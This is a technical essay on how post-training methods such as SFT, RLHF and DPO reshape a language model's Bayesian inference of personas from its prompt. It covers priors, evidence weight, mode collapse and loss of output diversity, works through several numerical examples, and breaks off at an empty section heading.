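# How post-training changes the way language models infer and adopt personas from context

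## Background: personas as hypotheses, and three ways training could change them

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Developers train it in two phases. In the first, pretraining, they run the model over a very large body of text and adjust its parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This produces a base model, which only continues text. Given the first half of an angry letter to a newspaper, it writes the second half. Given a bare question, it may write an answer, but it may also write four more questions, because its training text includes exam papers.

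Post-training is everything developers do after pretraining to turn the base model into an assistant that answers requests. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where the model is still trained to predict the next token, but on example responses of the kind a good assistant would give. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) often follows. People compare pairs of responses, and a separate reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. Training then pushes the language model towards responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of pairs without a reward model, and raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one.

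A post-trained model normally receives its text inside a chat template, the markup that separates the user's turns from the assistant's. The template usually includes role markers for the user and the assistant, and special tokens such as one for the beginning of the text (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025, *The Price of Format*). The prompt ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model is still continuing a text, but the text is now a dialogue in which the assistant speaks next.

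Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) complain in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* that the literature uses the word "persona" vaguely. They define it through the process that produces text, as the set of latent characteristics, such as traits, values and style, that persist across one speaker's documents. Someone can write formally at work and casually to friends and still have a single persona, because the way they respond to each situation stays constant, so we can predict their behaviour from the persona and the situation together.

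Inferring personas in this sense should help a model trained only on prediction, because if speakers are consistent, working out who is writing makes the rest of the text easier to predict. Minder and colleagues hypothesize that pretraining teaches models to make this inference. They connect this hypothesis with the persona selection model, in which post-training assembles the assistant from personas the base model has already learned.

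### A mixture of possible writers

In symbols, the idea is that a model's probability for the next piece of text is an average over the personas that might be writing:

p(next text | context) = Σ p(next text | persona, context) × p(persona | context)

The sum runs over all personas. The first factor is how likely each persona is to write a given next word, and the second is how probable that persona is given the context so far. Suppose the context leaves two candidates, a cynic at 70% and an optimist at 30%. The cynic would write "never" next with probability 0.2, and the optimist with probability 0.02. The model should then give "never" a probability of 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.146. As more of the letter arrives and the optimist becomes less plausible, this probability rises towards 0.2.

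The formula comes from work on in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) assumed that each document is generated by first drawing a hidden "concept". The concept sets the transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model, a chain of unseen states in which each state depends only on the one before. A model that predicts such documents perfectly has to infer the concept from the text. Their example is a prompt that gives Albert Einstein's nationality, then Gandhi's, and ends with "Marie Curie was". Wikipedia biographies tend to go from name to nationality to occupation, so the examples point to that concept, and the model completes the line with "Polish". Real documents do not jump from one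 person's nationality to another person's name, and much of the paper is a proof that the inference can succeed despite this mismatch. The proof assumes that the model fits the pretraining distribution exactly and that the hidden concept belongs to the family the model has learned.

Choi and Li (2024), in *PICLe*, replaced concepts with personas. They combined the decomposition of a language model into persona distributions from Wolf and colleagues (2023) with the Bayesian step from Xie and colleagues, which gives the formula above. *Simulators* (2022), an essay by janus, had already presented a less formal version. It calls the trained network a "simulator" and the characters in its text "simulacra". It describes the objective of predictive training as Bayes-optimal conditional inference over the training distribution, so it holds that a single predictor can produce characters with any goals,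 including opposite ones. It also borrows the philosopher David Chalmers's comparison of GPT-3 to a chameleon. The essay's argument is conceptual and includes no measurements, but the formula makes precise its picture of one network with many possible speakers.

In this formula, "prior" and "belief" are names for probabilities implied by the model's behaviour. The network need not store a list of personas or consciously weigh them. On its own, the formula has almost no content, because any distribution can be written as a mixture, even if the mixture has only one component. It gains content from two further claims. The first is that a manageable number of stable personas accounts for much of what the model writes. The second is that their probabilities change with the evidence according to Bayes' rule, which lets us calculate those changes.

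### How evidence adds up

The prior is the probability that the model's behaviour implies for a persona before the evidence. The likelihood is the probability that this persona would produce the observed text. By Bayes' rule, the posterior, which is the persona's probability after the evidence, is proportional to the prior times the likelihood.

With only two candidates, say a target persona and the assistant, it is easiest to work with odds, because the constant of proportionality cancels:

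posterior odds = prior odds × p(text | persona) / p(text | assistant)

Now let the text consist of n separate examples, each of them R times as probable under the persona as under the assistant. R is the likelihood ratio. Each example multiplies the odds by R, so n examples multiply them by R to the power n, and logarithms turn the product into a sum:

log-odds after n examples = log prior odds + n · log R

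This is a straight line. The prior sets its height at n = 0, and the likelihood ratio sets its slope. The persona becomes more probable than the assistant where the line crosses zero.

Real models need not take each example at full strength, and one more coefficient allows for that:

log-odds after n examples = log prior odds + K · n · log R

K is the evidence weight, and K = 1 is the full Bayesian update. It comes from *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, by Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024). They multiplied the number of examples by a fitted "efficiency coefficient" because models read token by token and some examples are more informative than others. (Dividing one term of their law by the other gives the rule above.) In their experiments on small models with synthetic data, K rose with the length of the examples. Its absolute size therefore depends on what counts as an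 example, so it is safest to compare two models' K on the same material.

Suppose each example answers a yes-or-no question in a way the persona would 80% of the time and the assistant 40% of the time, so R = 2. Suppose also that the persona's prior is 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. At K = 1, each example doubles the odds, which reach 16 to 19 after four examples and 32 to 19 after five. The persona's probability passes 50% at about 4.2 examples.

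If training cuts the prior a hundredfold, to 0.05%, the odds start at 1 to 1,999. Each example doubles them, so they become even after about 11 examples. If training instead leaves the prior at 5% but lowers K to about 0.39, each example multiplies the odds by roughly 1.3 instead of 2, and they again become even after about 11 examples.

| Examples seen | Prior 5%, K = 1 | Prior 0.05%, K = 1 | Prior 5%, K = 0.39 |
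|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.05% | 5% |
| 5 | 63% | 1.6% | 17% |
| 11 | 99% | 51% | 51% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 99.8% | 92% |

The model needs the same number of examples to switch to the persona whether training has changed only the prior or made evidence count for less, but the probabilities differ before and after the switch. With no examples, the persona's probability is 0.05% if only the prior has changed and 5% if evidence counts for less. After twenty examples, the probabilities are 99.8% and 92%. The assistant therefore keeps an 8% probability in the second case, about forty times its probability in the first.

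Two features of real text complicate the straight line. The first is that R varies, so two experiments with the same n may contain quite different amounts of evidence. Xie and colleagues show that the speed of the inference depends on the average log-likelihood ratio per example. This ratio depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another) between the text that the prompt draws on and the text the rival concept would produce. Longer examples carry more of this signal. If the signal is smaller than the disturbance from the unnatural joins between examples, the paper's guarantee fails and the model may never settle on the right concept. Choi and Li used the same quantity to choose statements for a prompt. They estimated how much more probable each candidate was under a copy of the model fine-tuned on the persona than under the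 original, and prompted with the three that scored highest. On Llama 2's chat model, this gave answers consistent with the persona 88.1% of the time, against 79.7% with three random statements from the same pool.

The other complication is diminishing returns. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same sum of log prior odds and log-likelihood ratio, but lets the evidence from N examples grow as N^(1−α), with α fitted to the data. The log-odds are b + γN^(1−α), where b represents the prior and γ the strength of the evidence. The crossing point is then (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α)), which makes the number of examples needed far more sensitive to the prior. If α were 0.5, for example, the crossing points in the worked example would be squared, to about 18 examples for the 5% prior and about 120 for the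 0.05% prior. A plot of the log-odds against N would also bend, which could be mistaken for a failure of Bayesian updating, but a plot against N^(1−α) would be straight.

### Three ways to change the updates

Training that turns a base model into an assistant could leave three different marks on this rule.

Training could change the prior. The assistant, or something close to it, would become the overwhelmingly probable writer before any evidence arrives, while each piece of evidence would keep its old force. On the log-odds scale, the whole line would move down without changing slope. Bigelow and colleagues produced this kind of shift with activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations. Steering changed the log-odds by a constant amount whatever the context held, and the learning curves moved left or right along the axis of examples. Users would notice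 the effect most when the context gives no evidence about the persona. A model whose prior has collapsed onto the assistant will tend to show default collapse, the concentration on one perspective when the prompt specifies none. Enough evidence will still bring back other personas, unless their prior probability is exactly zero.

Training could instead lower the evidence weight, so that the line starts at the same point but rises less steeply. Such a model may give varied answers to an open question yet respond only weakly to context. It has lost in-context steerability, the ability to change its output distribution in response to examples or instructions.

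Training could also make the rule stop describing the model at all, so that no prior and no K reproduce its behaviour. The log-odds might rise and then level off below the level the persona ought to reach. The model's answer might change when the same examples are reordered, whereas a product of likelihood ratios does not depend on the order of its factors. The model might give full weight to evidence for the assistant and hardly any to equally strong evidence against it. Some of these failures are easy to test for. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) reshuffled the earlier rounds of a task in which a model must learn a traveller's preferences from successive flight choices. The accuracy of the two fine-tuned models they tested did not change significantly. But a failed test would not by itself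 show that post-training was the cause, because Xie and colleagues found that the order of examples mattered even in small networks trained only on next-token prediction.

A good fit to a Bayesian law is also weak evidence that a model is doing Bayesian inference. Arora and colleagues fitted their law to seven instruction-tuned models and found that curves with no Bayesian derivation fitted about as well, so they describe the behaviour as compatible with a Bayesian reading but do not call the models Bayesian learners. Bigelow and colleagues fitted theirs to averages over many prompts, and an average can follow a smooth curve even when the individual responses do not.

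Training may also change the likelihoods, that is, what each persona would write. The slope of the line is K · log R, so a change in R tilts the line just as a change in K does. In the worked example, the assistant gave the persona's answer 40% of the time. If post-training makes the assistant a much more definite character that gives this answer only 5% of the time, R rises from 2 to 16, and one such answer is as much evidence as four were before. Even with the prior cut to 0.05%, the persona passes 50% after fewer than three examples, sooner than in the untouched model. A more definite assistant character can therefore make contrary evidence count for more. Conversely, if training pulls the other personas' text towards the assistant's, R approaches 1 and the line flattens while K stays the same.

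The slope alone gives only the product. Separating its factors requires knowing what each character writes when its identity is not in doubt, and the two ends of the curve provide some of this information. After a very long context, the model's answers should be close to the persona's own, and before any context, they should be close to those of whatever character dominates the prior. Arora and colleagues fit these probabilities separately from K, but they warn that the ones nobody observes directly, such as the probability of one task's examples under another task, are prone to overfitting. In synthetic experiments, the researcher also chooses the mixture and can check the fitted prior against it. But *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) points out that for a model trained on ordinary text, there is no known prior over personas and no ideal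 posterior to serve as the standard, so a researcher has to infer both from the model.

One slope may not fit all personas. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) compares base and trained versions of several model families and reports that training can make a model more responsive to personas overall but less responsive to a particular attribute. A single K for the effect of post-training may therefore be an average over changes in opposite directions.

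### What else differs between a base model and an assistant

The simplest experiment is to give a base model and its post-trained counterpart the same evidence and compare the two lines, but the models differ in more than how they treat personas.

The chat template is the most immediate difference. Yun and colleagues changed only the prompt format, not the model. They gave five instruction-tuned models nine open-ended tasks, each once inside the full template and once as a bare instruction. The bare instruction produced more diverse output in 41 of the 45 comparisons. For Llama 3 8B Instruct on one set of story completions, it doubled the average distance in meaning between responses to the same prompt, from 0.19 to 0.38. Even plain-text speaker labels, without any special tokens, kept diversity well below the level of the bare instruction. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to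 Think About?* (2026) reports a similar effect across fourteen models asked for a metaphor about time. Inside the template, nearly all of them wrote that time is a river or a weaver, while without it they also used mirrors, architects, currency and shadows.

The template is strong evidence for the assistant persona, and the model sees it before the first example. It adds a constant to the log-odds, exactly as a changed prior would. A study that gives the post-trained model its template and the base model plain text will therefore find a lower prior for every other persona, even if the two models would treat plain text alike. One remedy is to give both models the same plain prompt, as *Represented but misread* (2026) does in a study of how well models judge the authorship of a text. It measures d′, which separates true discrimination from a general bias towards one answer. Post-training lowered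 d′ by between 0.45 and 0.95 in all three comparisons where both models' answers varied enough to be informative. That there were only three suggests that using plain prompts may leave few usable comparisons. Plain prompts are suited to testing how training changed the model's reading of ordinary prose, but the template is needed to test the assistant as people actually use it.

General ability is harder to hold constant. When Arora and colleagues compared the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B, the instruct version was better at learning from examples on every kind of task except harmful requests, and the base version's performance degraded. A steeper line for some persona may therefore only show that the post-trained model is better at detecting and continuing patterns in a prompt. The natural control is to give both models a task with no persona and check whether persona evidence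 gained or lost influence relative to examples in general. This assumes that ability carries over equally from one task to the other, which may not be true.

The third confound is how a model turns what it has inferred into an answer. Tsvilodub and colleagues distinguish a model's beliefs about the traveller, the probabilities with which it would recommend each flight, and the recommendation itself. Two models can hold the same beliefs and differ in how decisively they answer. The study used versions of Gemma 2 9B that Qiu and colleagues (2026) had fine-tuned. These models put so much more probability on the chosen flight than an ideal Bayesian assistant's beliefs would warrant that Tsvilodub and colleagues had to sharpen the ideal assistant's choices by a factor of four to make a fair comparison. In the version trained on the traveller's true choices, the beliefs read from the model's internal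 states also contained more information than its recommendations used.

Sharpening can be mistaken for a change in the prior or the evidence weight. Suppose that training doubles the log-odds of the answers but leaves the beliefs unchanged. A persona with a 5% prior then appears to start at 0.28%, as if its prior had fallen, and the slope doubles, as if the evidence weight had risen. The crossing point stays at 4.2 examples because the log-odds there are zero. A shift in the crossing point therefore shows that something besides sharpening has happened, though it can't distinguish a lower prior from a lower K. Sharpening also weakens any inference from mode collapse, the concentration of outputs on a few answers where many are valid. A model may collapse because one persona now dominates the prior, or because it has become more decisive about every answer, whichever persona it adopts.

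The context can specify a persona in two ways. It can contain text the persona would have written, from which the model has to infer the persona, or it can instruct the model to be that persona. For a base model, the instruction is just more text, and it is evidence for the persona to the extent that such instructions tend to precede text in that persona's voice. For a post-trained model, it is also a request, and post-training rewards complying with requests. A model could therefore get better at following instructions to adopt a persona while getting worse at inferring one from text.

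Choi and Li's results suggest that stating a persona and giving examples of it are far from interchangeable. They asked models whether they would say each of a series of statements, half of which fitted the persona, so guessing would score about 50%. Llama 2's chat model scored 65.5% with no information about the persona. Its score fell to 53.9% when it was told to assume the persona and given only the name, but rose to 74.9% with a one-sentence description and 79.7% with three random examples. Vicuna, which its developers fine-tuned from the Llama 2 base model without RLHF, stayed at 50% under both kinds of instruction and reached 72.8% with the examples. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) reports another failure of stated personas, in which telling models about a particular participant in an experiment did not improve their predictions of what that individual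 would do. That finding is about descriptions, so models might still learn a good deal from a page of the person's own writing.

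## What the training objectives do to a mixture of personas

The optimum of a post-training objective is the output distribution that a model with unlimited capacity would reach after unlimited training. Real models stop short of it, but we can derive it exactly for a mixture of personas and see whether the method acts on the prior, the likelihoods or the evidence weight.

### SFT favours whoever wrote the examples

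In hard-label SFT, the simplest form, each training prompt has a single target response. The model minimizes its loss by giving that response probability one, as Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer note in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026). At this optimum, the model keeps none of the base model's mixture on the training prompts, however probable the other personas were before. The loss sets no target for any other prompt.

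A model that already contains many personas can fit thousands of such responses by raising the weight of the persona that would write them, which is easier than learning each response separately. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) analyses a simplified version of this. Its model is a mixture of an "old" and a "new" component, both bell curves that already match the true distributions exactly, and training can change only the weight w of the old one. When the training data come only from the new distribution, the best value of w is zero. If the two components never produce the same output, the loss is log(1/(1−w)) plus a constant, so any weight on the old component increases the loss.

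Each training step lowers the log-odds of w, the weight on the old component of the mixture, in proportion to the gap between w and the average posterior probability that the old component produced the training examples. Suppose the old component, which contains the other personas, starts with half the weight, and examples of good assistant behaviour give it an average posterior of 2%. Training lowers its weight, which lowers its posterior further, so the weight keeps falling toward zero. If a fraction λ of the training data comes from the old distribution, however, the optimum is w = λ.

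This changes only the prior, since the components stay intact. But the model does not include context, so the result does not show how a network trained this way would respond to evidence in a prompt.

### The RLHF optimum and its Bayesian reading

RLHF rewards responses and charges for moving away from the starting model, which is usually the SFT model rather than the base model. Training maximizes

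average reward − (1/β) × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' output distributions. A larger β reduces the penalty on this divergence. Many papers use β for the coefficient of the penalty, which here is 1/β, so β = 50 corresponds to a KL coefficient of 0.02.

The optimum has a closed form. With p₀ for the starting model,

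p*(response | prompt) = p₀(response | prompt) × exp(β · reward) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities for each prompt sum to one. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read this as Bayes' rule. The starting model is the prior, exp(β · reward) plays the part of the likelihood, and the trained model is the posterior. They also show that maximizing the objective is the same as minimizing the KL divergence from the trained model to this posterior, a standard way of approximating Bayesian inference known as variational inference.

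On this reading, the model remains a distribution over responses only because of the penalty. Without it, the best policy is to produce the highest-scoring response every time, and Korbak and colleagues stress that this holds even with a perfect reward function and perfect exploration. The strength of the penalty, β, determines how much the evidence counts. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes a strong penalty as giving a modest update, and a very weak one as equivalent to taking the evidence as absolute truth.

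"Bayesian" here describes a single update to the distribution over whole responses, made during training. It does not imply that the trained model will infer personas from a prompt in a Bayesian way. To find out whether it would, we have to substitute the mixture formula into the optimum. Korbak and colleagues do not take that step, so the next two subsections derive the result from the two formulas.

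### If the reward depends only on the persona

Suppose each response reveals which persona wrote it, and the reward depends on nothing else: everything the assistant writes earns one score, and everything the cynic writes earns another. The exponential factor is then the same for all of a persona's responses, so it attaches to the persona's weight:

p*(response | prompt) ∝ Σ p₀(persona | prompt) × exp(β · reward of persona) × p₀(response | persona, prompt)

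This is the old mixture with new weights. Each persona still writes exactly what it wrote before. If the assistant earns Δ more than a target persona, training divides the persona's odds against the assistant by exp(βΔ). When the prompt contains n examples of the persona's text, each with likelihood ratio R, this gives

log-odds after n examples = log prior odds − βΔ + n · log R

The reward lowers the line by a constant, βΔ, but leaves its slope at log R, so K = 1 and later evidence keeps its full effect. The model therefore needs βΔ / log R more examples to switch. For the persona with a 5% prior and R = 2, a shift of βΔ = 5 moves the crossing point from about 4.2 examples to about 11.5.

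The result holds only if Δ is the same for every prompt, but human raters see the prompt, and their preferences may change with it. Suppose each further example of hostile writing in the prompt makes raters favour the assistant's reply over a hostile one by another 0.01 of reward. At β = 50, this lowers the slope by 0.5, from log 2 = 0.69 to 0.19, which looks like an evidence weight of 0.28. If raters instead reward replies that match the character in the prompt, Δ shrinks as the evidence builds up and K appears to exceed 1. A model could therefore show a lower evidence weight because the reward favours it.

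### If the reward depends on the response

Reward models score text, and one persona can write both good and bad responses. The factor exp(β · reward) therefore changes both the likelihoods and the prior. Each persona becomes more likely to write responses that score well, and its weight in the mixture is multiplied by the average of exp(β · reward) over the responses it gave before training, then renormalized.

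Suppose a cynic persona replies rudely 80% of the time and an assistant persona does so 10% of the time. If the reward multiplies the odds of a polite reply by 148, then at the optimum the cynic is rude 2.6% of the time and the assistant 0.07%. The odds of the model adopting the cynic rather than the assistant also fall by a factor of 4.4, because fewer of the cynic's original responses scored well.

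Rudeness would be a misleading measure of the persona. Even after enough examples to identify the persona as the cynic with certainty, the model's rate of rude replies would level off at 2.6%, far below the base model's 80%. This would look like a failure of Bayesian updating, even though the inference about the persona is perfect.

Training also changes the likelihood ratios. A rude reply used to be 8 times as probable from the cynic as from the assistant, and is now 35 times as probable. A polite reply used to be clear evidence against the cynic, but is now almost no evidence either way because both characters are nearly always polite. For replies the model writes itself, the change in the ratios cancels the change in the prior, so a rude reply leaves the same posterior odds as before training.

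The formula for the optimum changes what the model writes after a prompt, but not how it interprets examples in the prompt. The weights p₀(persona | prompt) still come from the starting model, so the examples are interpreted with the old likelihoods. A real network, however, uses the same parameters to process a prompt and to write a reply. If training on replies also changes how the network processes prompts, a single rude example could become much stronger evidence about the persona than it was before training, and a polite one could become almost worthless as evidence.

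### How a slight preference becomes near-certainty

Because the reward appears in an exponent, small differences in reward can change the odds greatly. Dierking and colleagues state that if every response from one perspective earns at least Δ more than every response from the opposing one, training multiplies the odds between them by at least exp(βΔ). With Δ = 0.1 and β = 50, even odds become at least e⁵ (about 148) to 1, which gives the favoured perspective a probability of at least 99.3%.

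RLHF usually fits its reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the chance that a rater prefers the higher-scoring response is 1/(1 + exp(−gap)). A gap of 0.1 is therefore a slight preference, with 52.5% of raters favoring that response. The table shows what happens to a persona with this advantage, starting from 50% or 5%.

| β | KL coefficient | Odds multiplied by | From 50% | From 5% |
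|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 73% | 12.5% |
| 50 | 0.02 | 148 | 99.3% | 89% |
| 100 | 0.01 | about 22,000 | 99.995% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | e¹⁰⁰ | practically 100% | practically 100% |

The 5% persona overtakes its rival at a β of about 29, where its reward advantage exactly offsets its lower prior. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) derive this balancing point for any two responses in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. They describe a KL coefficient of 0.001, the last row of the table, as commonly used. They conclude that successful training removes diversity because the objective's optimum puts nearly all its probability on one kind of response, so a better optimizer would only reach that optimum more reliably.

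That conclusion seems to conflict with a corollary in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) that KL regularization prevents mode collapse, since every response the reference model could produce keeps a nonzero probability. Both are true, because a response with probability e⁻¹⁰⁰ is possible but will never be sampled in practice. The difference between zero and a tiny probability still matters for personas in context, because evidence can make any persona likely again if its prior is not exactly zero. With R = 2, though, it takes about 144 extra examples to cancel a shift of 100.

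When two responses earn equal rewards, KL-regularized training keeps their relative odds exactly as they were in the starting model, at any β, so it never helps a rare answer catch up with an equally good common one. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, by asking it to choose randomly between 1 and 2 and giving full reward for either number. With ordinary KL regularization, all but one of the runs ended up producing only one number, in most cases 1, which the base model already favoured.

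The formula explains only part of this result. It predicts that 1 and 2 should keep their original ratio, so unless that ratio was extremely lopsided, every run should have kept producing both numbers, and none should have settled on 2. Something in the training process must have added to the collapse. The optimum also matters. When GX-Chen and colleagues raised the reward of the less probable number just enough to make the two equally probable at the optimum, many runs kept producing both about equally often.

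*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2026) instead attributes the loss of diversity to the direction of the KL divergence that RL minimizes between the model and its target. This "reverse" divergence averages over the model's own output, so it penalizes a model only slightly for ignoring part of what the target contains. GX-Chen and colleagues limit that explanation to models too inflexible to match the target, because both directions have the same optimum for a model that is flexible enough. A language model partway through training has not reached that optimum, so the direction could still affect which personas it loses along the way.

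### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, apply a different standard, that the trained model should reproduce the proportions in people's preferences. An answer preferred by 51% of raters should appear 51% of the time, but maximizing reward alone would produce it every time. Adding the KL penalty does not solve the problem, because the optimum then also depends on the starting model. When the penalty's weight, β, is 1, the trained model's odds between two answers are the raters' odds multiplied by the starting model's. If 70% of raters prefer one answer and the starting model gives it a probability of 10%, the trained model gives it 21%.

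The distortion remains even if the reward model represents the raters perfectly, and stopping training early only reduces it. Replacing the KL divergence with another from the same broad family does not remove it. In the extreme case, called preference collapse, the starting model favors one answer so strongly that the other practically vanishes, whatever people prefer. Xiao and colleagues report that this is common. In pairs of responses they sampled from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the starting model's relative probability for one response was usually close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were spread far more evenly.

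This evidence is about strings of text and does not carry over directly to personas. Longer responses have lower probabilities because they contain more tokens, and Xiao and colleagues suggest that differences in length may cause the imbalance. Two answers that express the same view can differ enormously in probability. A persona's weight is a sum over everything it might write, so the weights of two personas can be balanced even when almost every pair of individual responses is not.

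Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for varied output, so that the optimum reflects only the reward model's preferences. A practical version of it reduced the divergence between the trained model's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. The drawback for persona inference is that this version uses the starting model's probabilities mainly to exclude implausible responses, and those probabilities reflect what the model has inferred from the prompt as well as its biases. Among the plausible responses, evidence about a persona would affect the output only if the reward model's scores reflected it.

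### DPO and the size of the gap

DPO is designed to reach the same optimum as RLHF. For each pair of responses, it calculates the difference in how much training has raised their log-probabilities relative to the starting model. The loss falls as this difference grows in favour of the preferred response. If the data cover all possible responses and follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the persona-level and response-level results for RLHF apply unchanged. When a share q of raters prefers one response, training multiplies its odds against the other by (q/(1−q)) to the power β. A 51% majority gives a factor of 1.5 at β = 10 and 7.4 at β = 50. If raters are unanimous, there is no finite optimum at any β, because the loss keeps falling as the difference grows. The difference is then limited only by when training stops.

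The loss also depends only on the ratio between the two probabilities, not on how high either one is. Suppose a model gives the preferred and rejected responses 10% each. Training could raise the preferred response to 20% and leave the rejected one at 10%, for a ratio of 2, or it could lower them to 5% and 1%, for a ratio of 5. The second outcome gives the lower loss, even though the preferred response has lost half its probability and the total for all responses outside the pair has grown from 80% to 94%.

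DPO can lower the probability of both responses in a pair because real datasets compare only a tiny fraction of possible responses, and the loss doesn't depend on the probabilities of the rest. If the data compared every response with every other, the ratios together would fix each response's probability, and this could not happen. The lost probability might go to better answers in the assistant's voice or to a character that neither response came from. The formula allows this but doesn't determine how often it happens. A fall in the probability of assistant-like text after DPO therefore would not show that the preferences disfavored the assistant.

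### A preference for typical text

So far, the rewards could favour any persona. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that they lean systematically towards familiar text. The idea comes from psychological research in which people prefer what is familiar and easy to process. In their model, the reward is the true quality of a response plus α times its log-probability under the base model. At the RLHF optimum, the extra term raises the starting probabilities to a power:

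p*(response | prompt) ∝ p₀(response | prompt)^γ × exp(β · true quality), with γ = 1 + αβ

If the base model splits its probability 70 to 30 between two equally good responses, γ = 2 changes the split to 84 to 16. Equal rewards therefore no longer protect the base model's split, as they did in GX-Chen and colleagues' analysis.

Zhang and colleagues draw their evidence from HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for each response's correctness and overall helpfulness. Among responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, they found that raters gave higher helpfulness ratings to those to which a base model assigned higher probability. Correctness is only one part of quality, and probable text may also be clearer or better organized, so some of the apparent bias may be reasonable judgement. Whatever the raters' reasons, a reward that rises with the base model's log-probability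 sharpens the distribution at the optimum.

They also tested a way around the collapse, called verbalized sampling, in which the user requests five jokes about coffee with their probabilities instead of one joke. They argue that the most typical answer to a request for one joke is a single well-known joke, while the most typical answer to a request for five is a spread of jokes close to what the model learned in pretraining. In creative writing, verbalized sampling made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct requests did. The gain shows that the model could still produce variety that direct requests didn't bring out. It is weaker evidence about what caused the collapse, since the same prompt could also help if the reward had favoured one style for some other reason.

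The typicality account implies a prediction about personas that is not in the original paper. If personas write distinct but equally good texts, raising every probability to the power γ multiplies the log-odds between personas by γ and adds a constant. The multiplication sharpens the mixture, so an improbable persona starts even lower, but each example in the context shifts the odds more. The constant favours personas whose answers vary less. For example, when γ = 2, the odds of a persona with ten equally likely answers fall by a factor of 5 relative to an assistant with two. A preference for typical text therefore narrows the model's default mix of personas and makes the model more responsive to context, so it cannot by itself explain a loss of in-context steerability.

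### From the optimum to a trained network

Training ends after a finite number of steps, and the chosen β may not predict well where it ends. *Conditioning Predictive Models* reports that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping once the model has moved a given distance. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account does not explain why reward grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence during training. Some training runs have no KL penalty, and Lambert points out in lecture slides on RLHF that the Bayesian reading does not apply to them.

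RL also learns only from the responses it samples. A persona with a probability of 0.1% is absent from 94% of batches of 64 responses, and those batches contain nothing to protect it. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan call this starvation, and show that it can make RL behave like SFT on new data alone, even when the objective would preserve the old behaviour. This kind of chance might explain why some of the runs with 1 and 2 settled on the less favoured number. *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, a forum post, suggests that the cause may instead be the rule that turns rewards into parameter changes, and proposes a rule that gives each action only a finite amount of reinforcement.

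The derivations also assume that each probability can change independently, but a network's personas share parameters, so training one can alter what another writes. In the two-component model, RL disturbs the old component exponentially less as the distance between the components grows. If the same holds for personas, training should distort characters that resemble the assistant more than it distorts dissimilar ones.

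Shared parameters also determine what happens on prompts that training never included. Dierking and colleagues trained models towards one side of a cultural disagreement and found that the shift was about as strong on topics left out of training entirely. It also spread from multiple-choice questions to answers in the model's own words. The training objective does not require this spread, because its optimum is separate for each prompt and would allow a model to change completely on its training questions while staying the same everywhere else.

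## Narrower output when the context implies no persona

A request such as "Write a metaphor about time" gives a model almost no evidence about who should be writing, so its answers depend on its prior over personas and on what each persona tends to write. Post-trained models usually give less varied answers to such requests than base models do. Their prior may have collapsed onto a single assistant, but a change in what each persona tends to write could also reduce variety, even if the model kept every persona.

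### Three sources of low entropy

Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability. It is zero if the model always gives the same answer, and it rises as the model divides its probability more evenly among more answers. For a mixture of personas, it splits into two parts:

entropy of the answers = average entropy within a persona + information an answer gives about its persona

If every answer reveals which persona wrote it, the last term equals the entropy of the prior over personas. Training can therefore lower the total by leaving fewer personas or by making each one more repetitive. It can also raise each answer's probability to a power above one and renormalize, which makes likely answers likelier whichever persona gives them. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly sampling favours probable tokens, rescales the probabilities in the same way at each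 token.

Suppose a model comments on a new bus timetable as an assistant 80% of the time and as a cynic 20% of the time. Each character makes its usual comment 80% of the time and an unusual one 20% of the time. The entropy of the model's comments is 1.44 bits, and each change in the table halves it.

| Comment | Before training | Only the assistant remains | One comment per character | Rescaled probabilities |
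|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant, usual | 64% | 80% | 80% | 86.7% |
| Assistant, unusual | 16% | 20% | 0% | 6.4% |
| Cynic, usual | 16% | 0% | 20% | 6.4% |
| Cynic, unusual | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Entropy in bits | 1.44 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

The cynic's share drops to zero if only the assistant remains, stays at 20% if each character has become repetitive, and falls to about 7% under rescaling. Entropy alone doesn't distinguish these cases, but they differ in how much evidence it would take to bring the cynic back.

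Rescaling is the easiest explanation to test because it keeps the answers in the same order of probability, and the opposite adjustment reverses it exactly. But researchers adjust the temperature token by token, so the reversal works only if training sharpened the probabilities the same way.

### The 2022 observations

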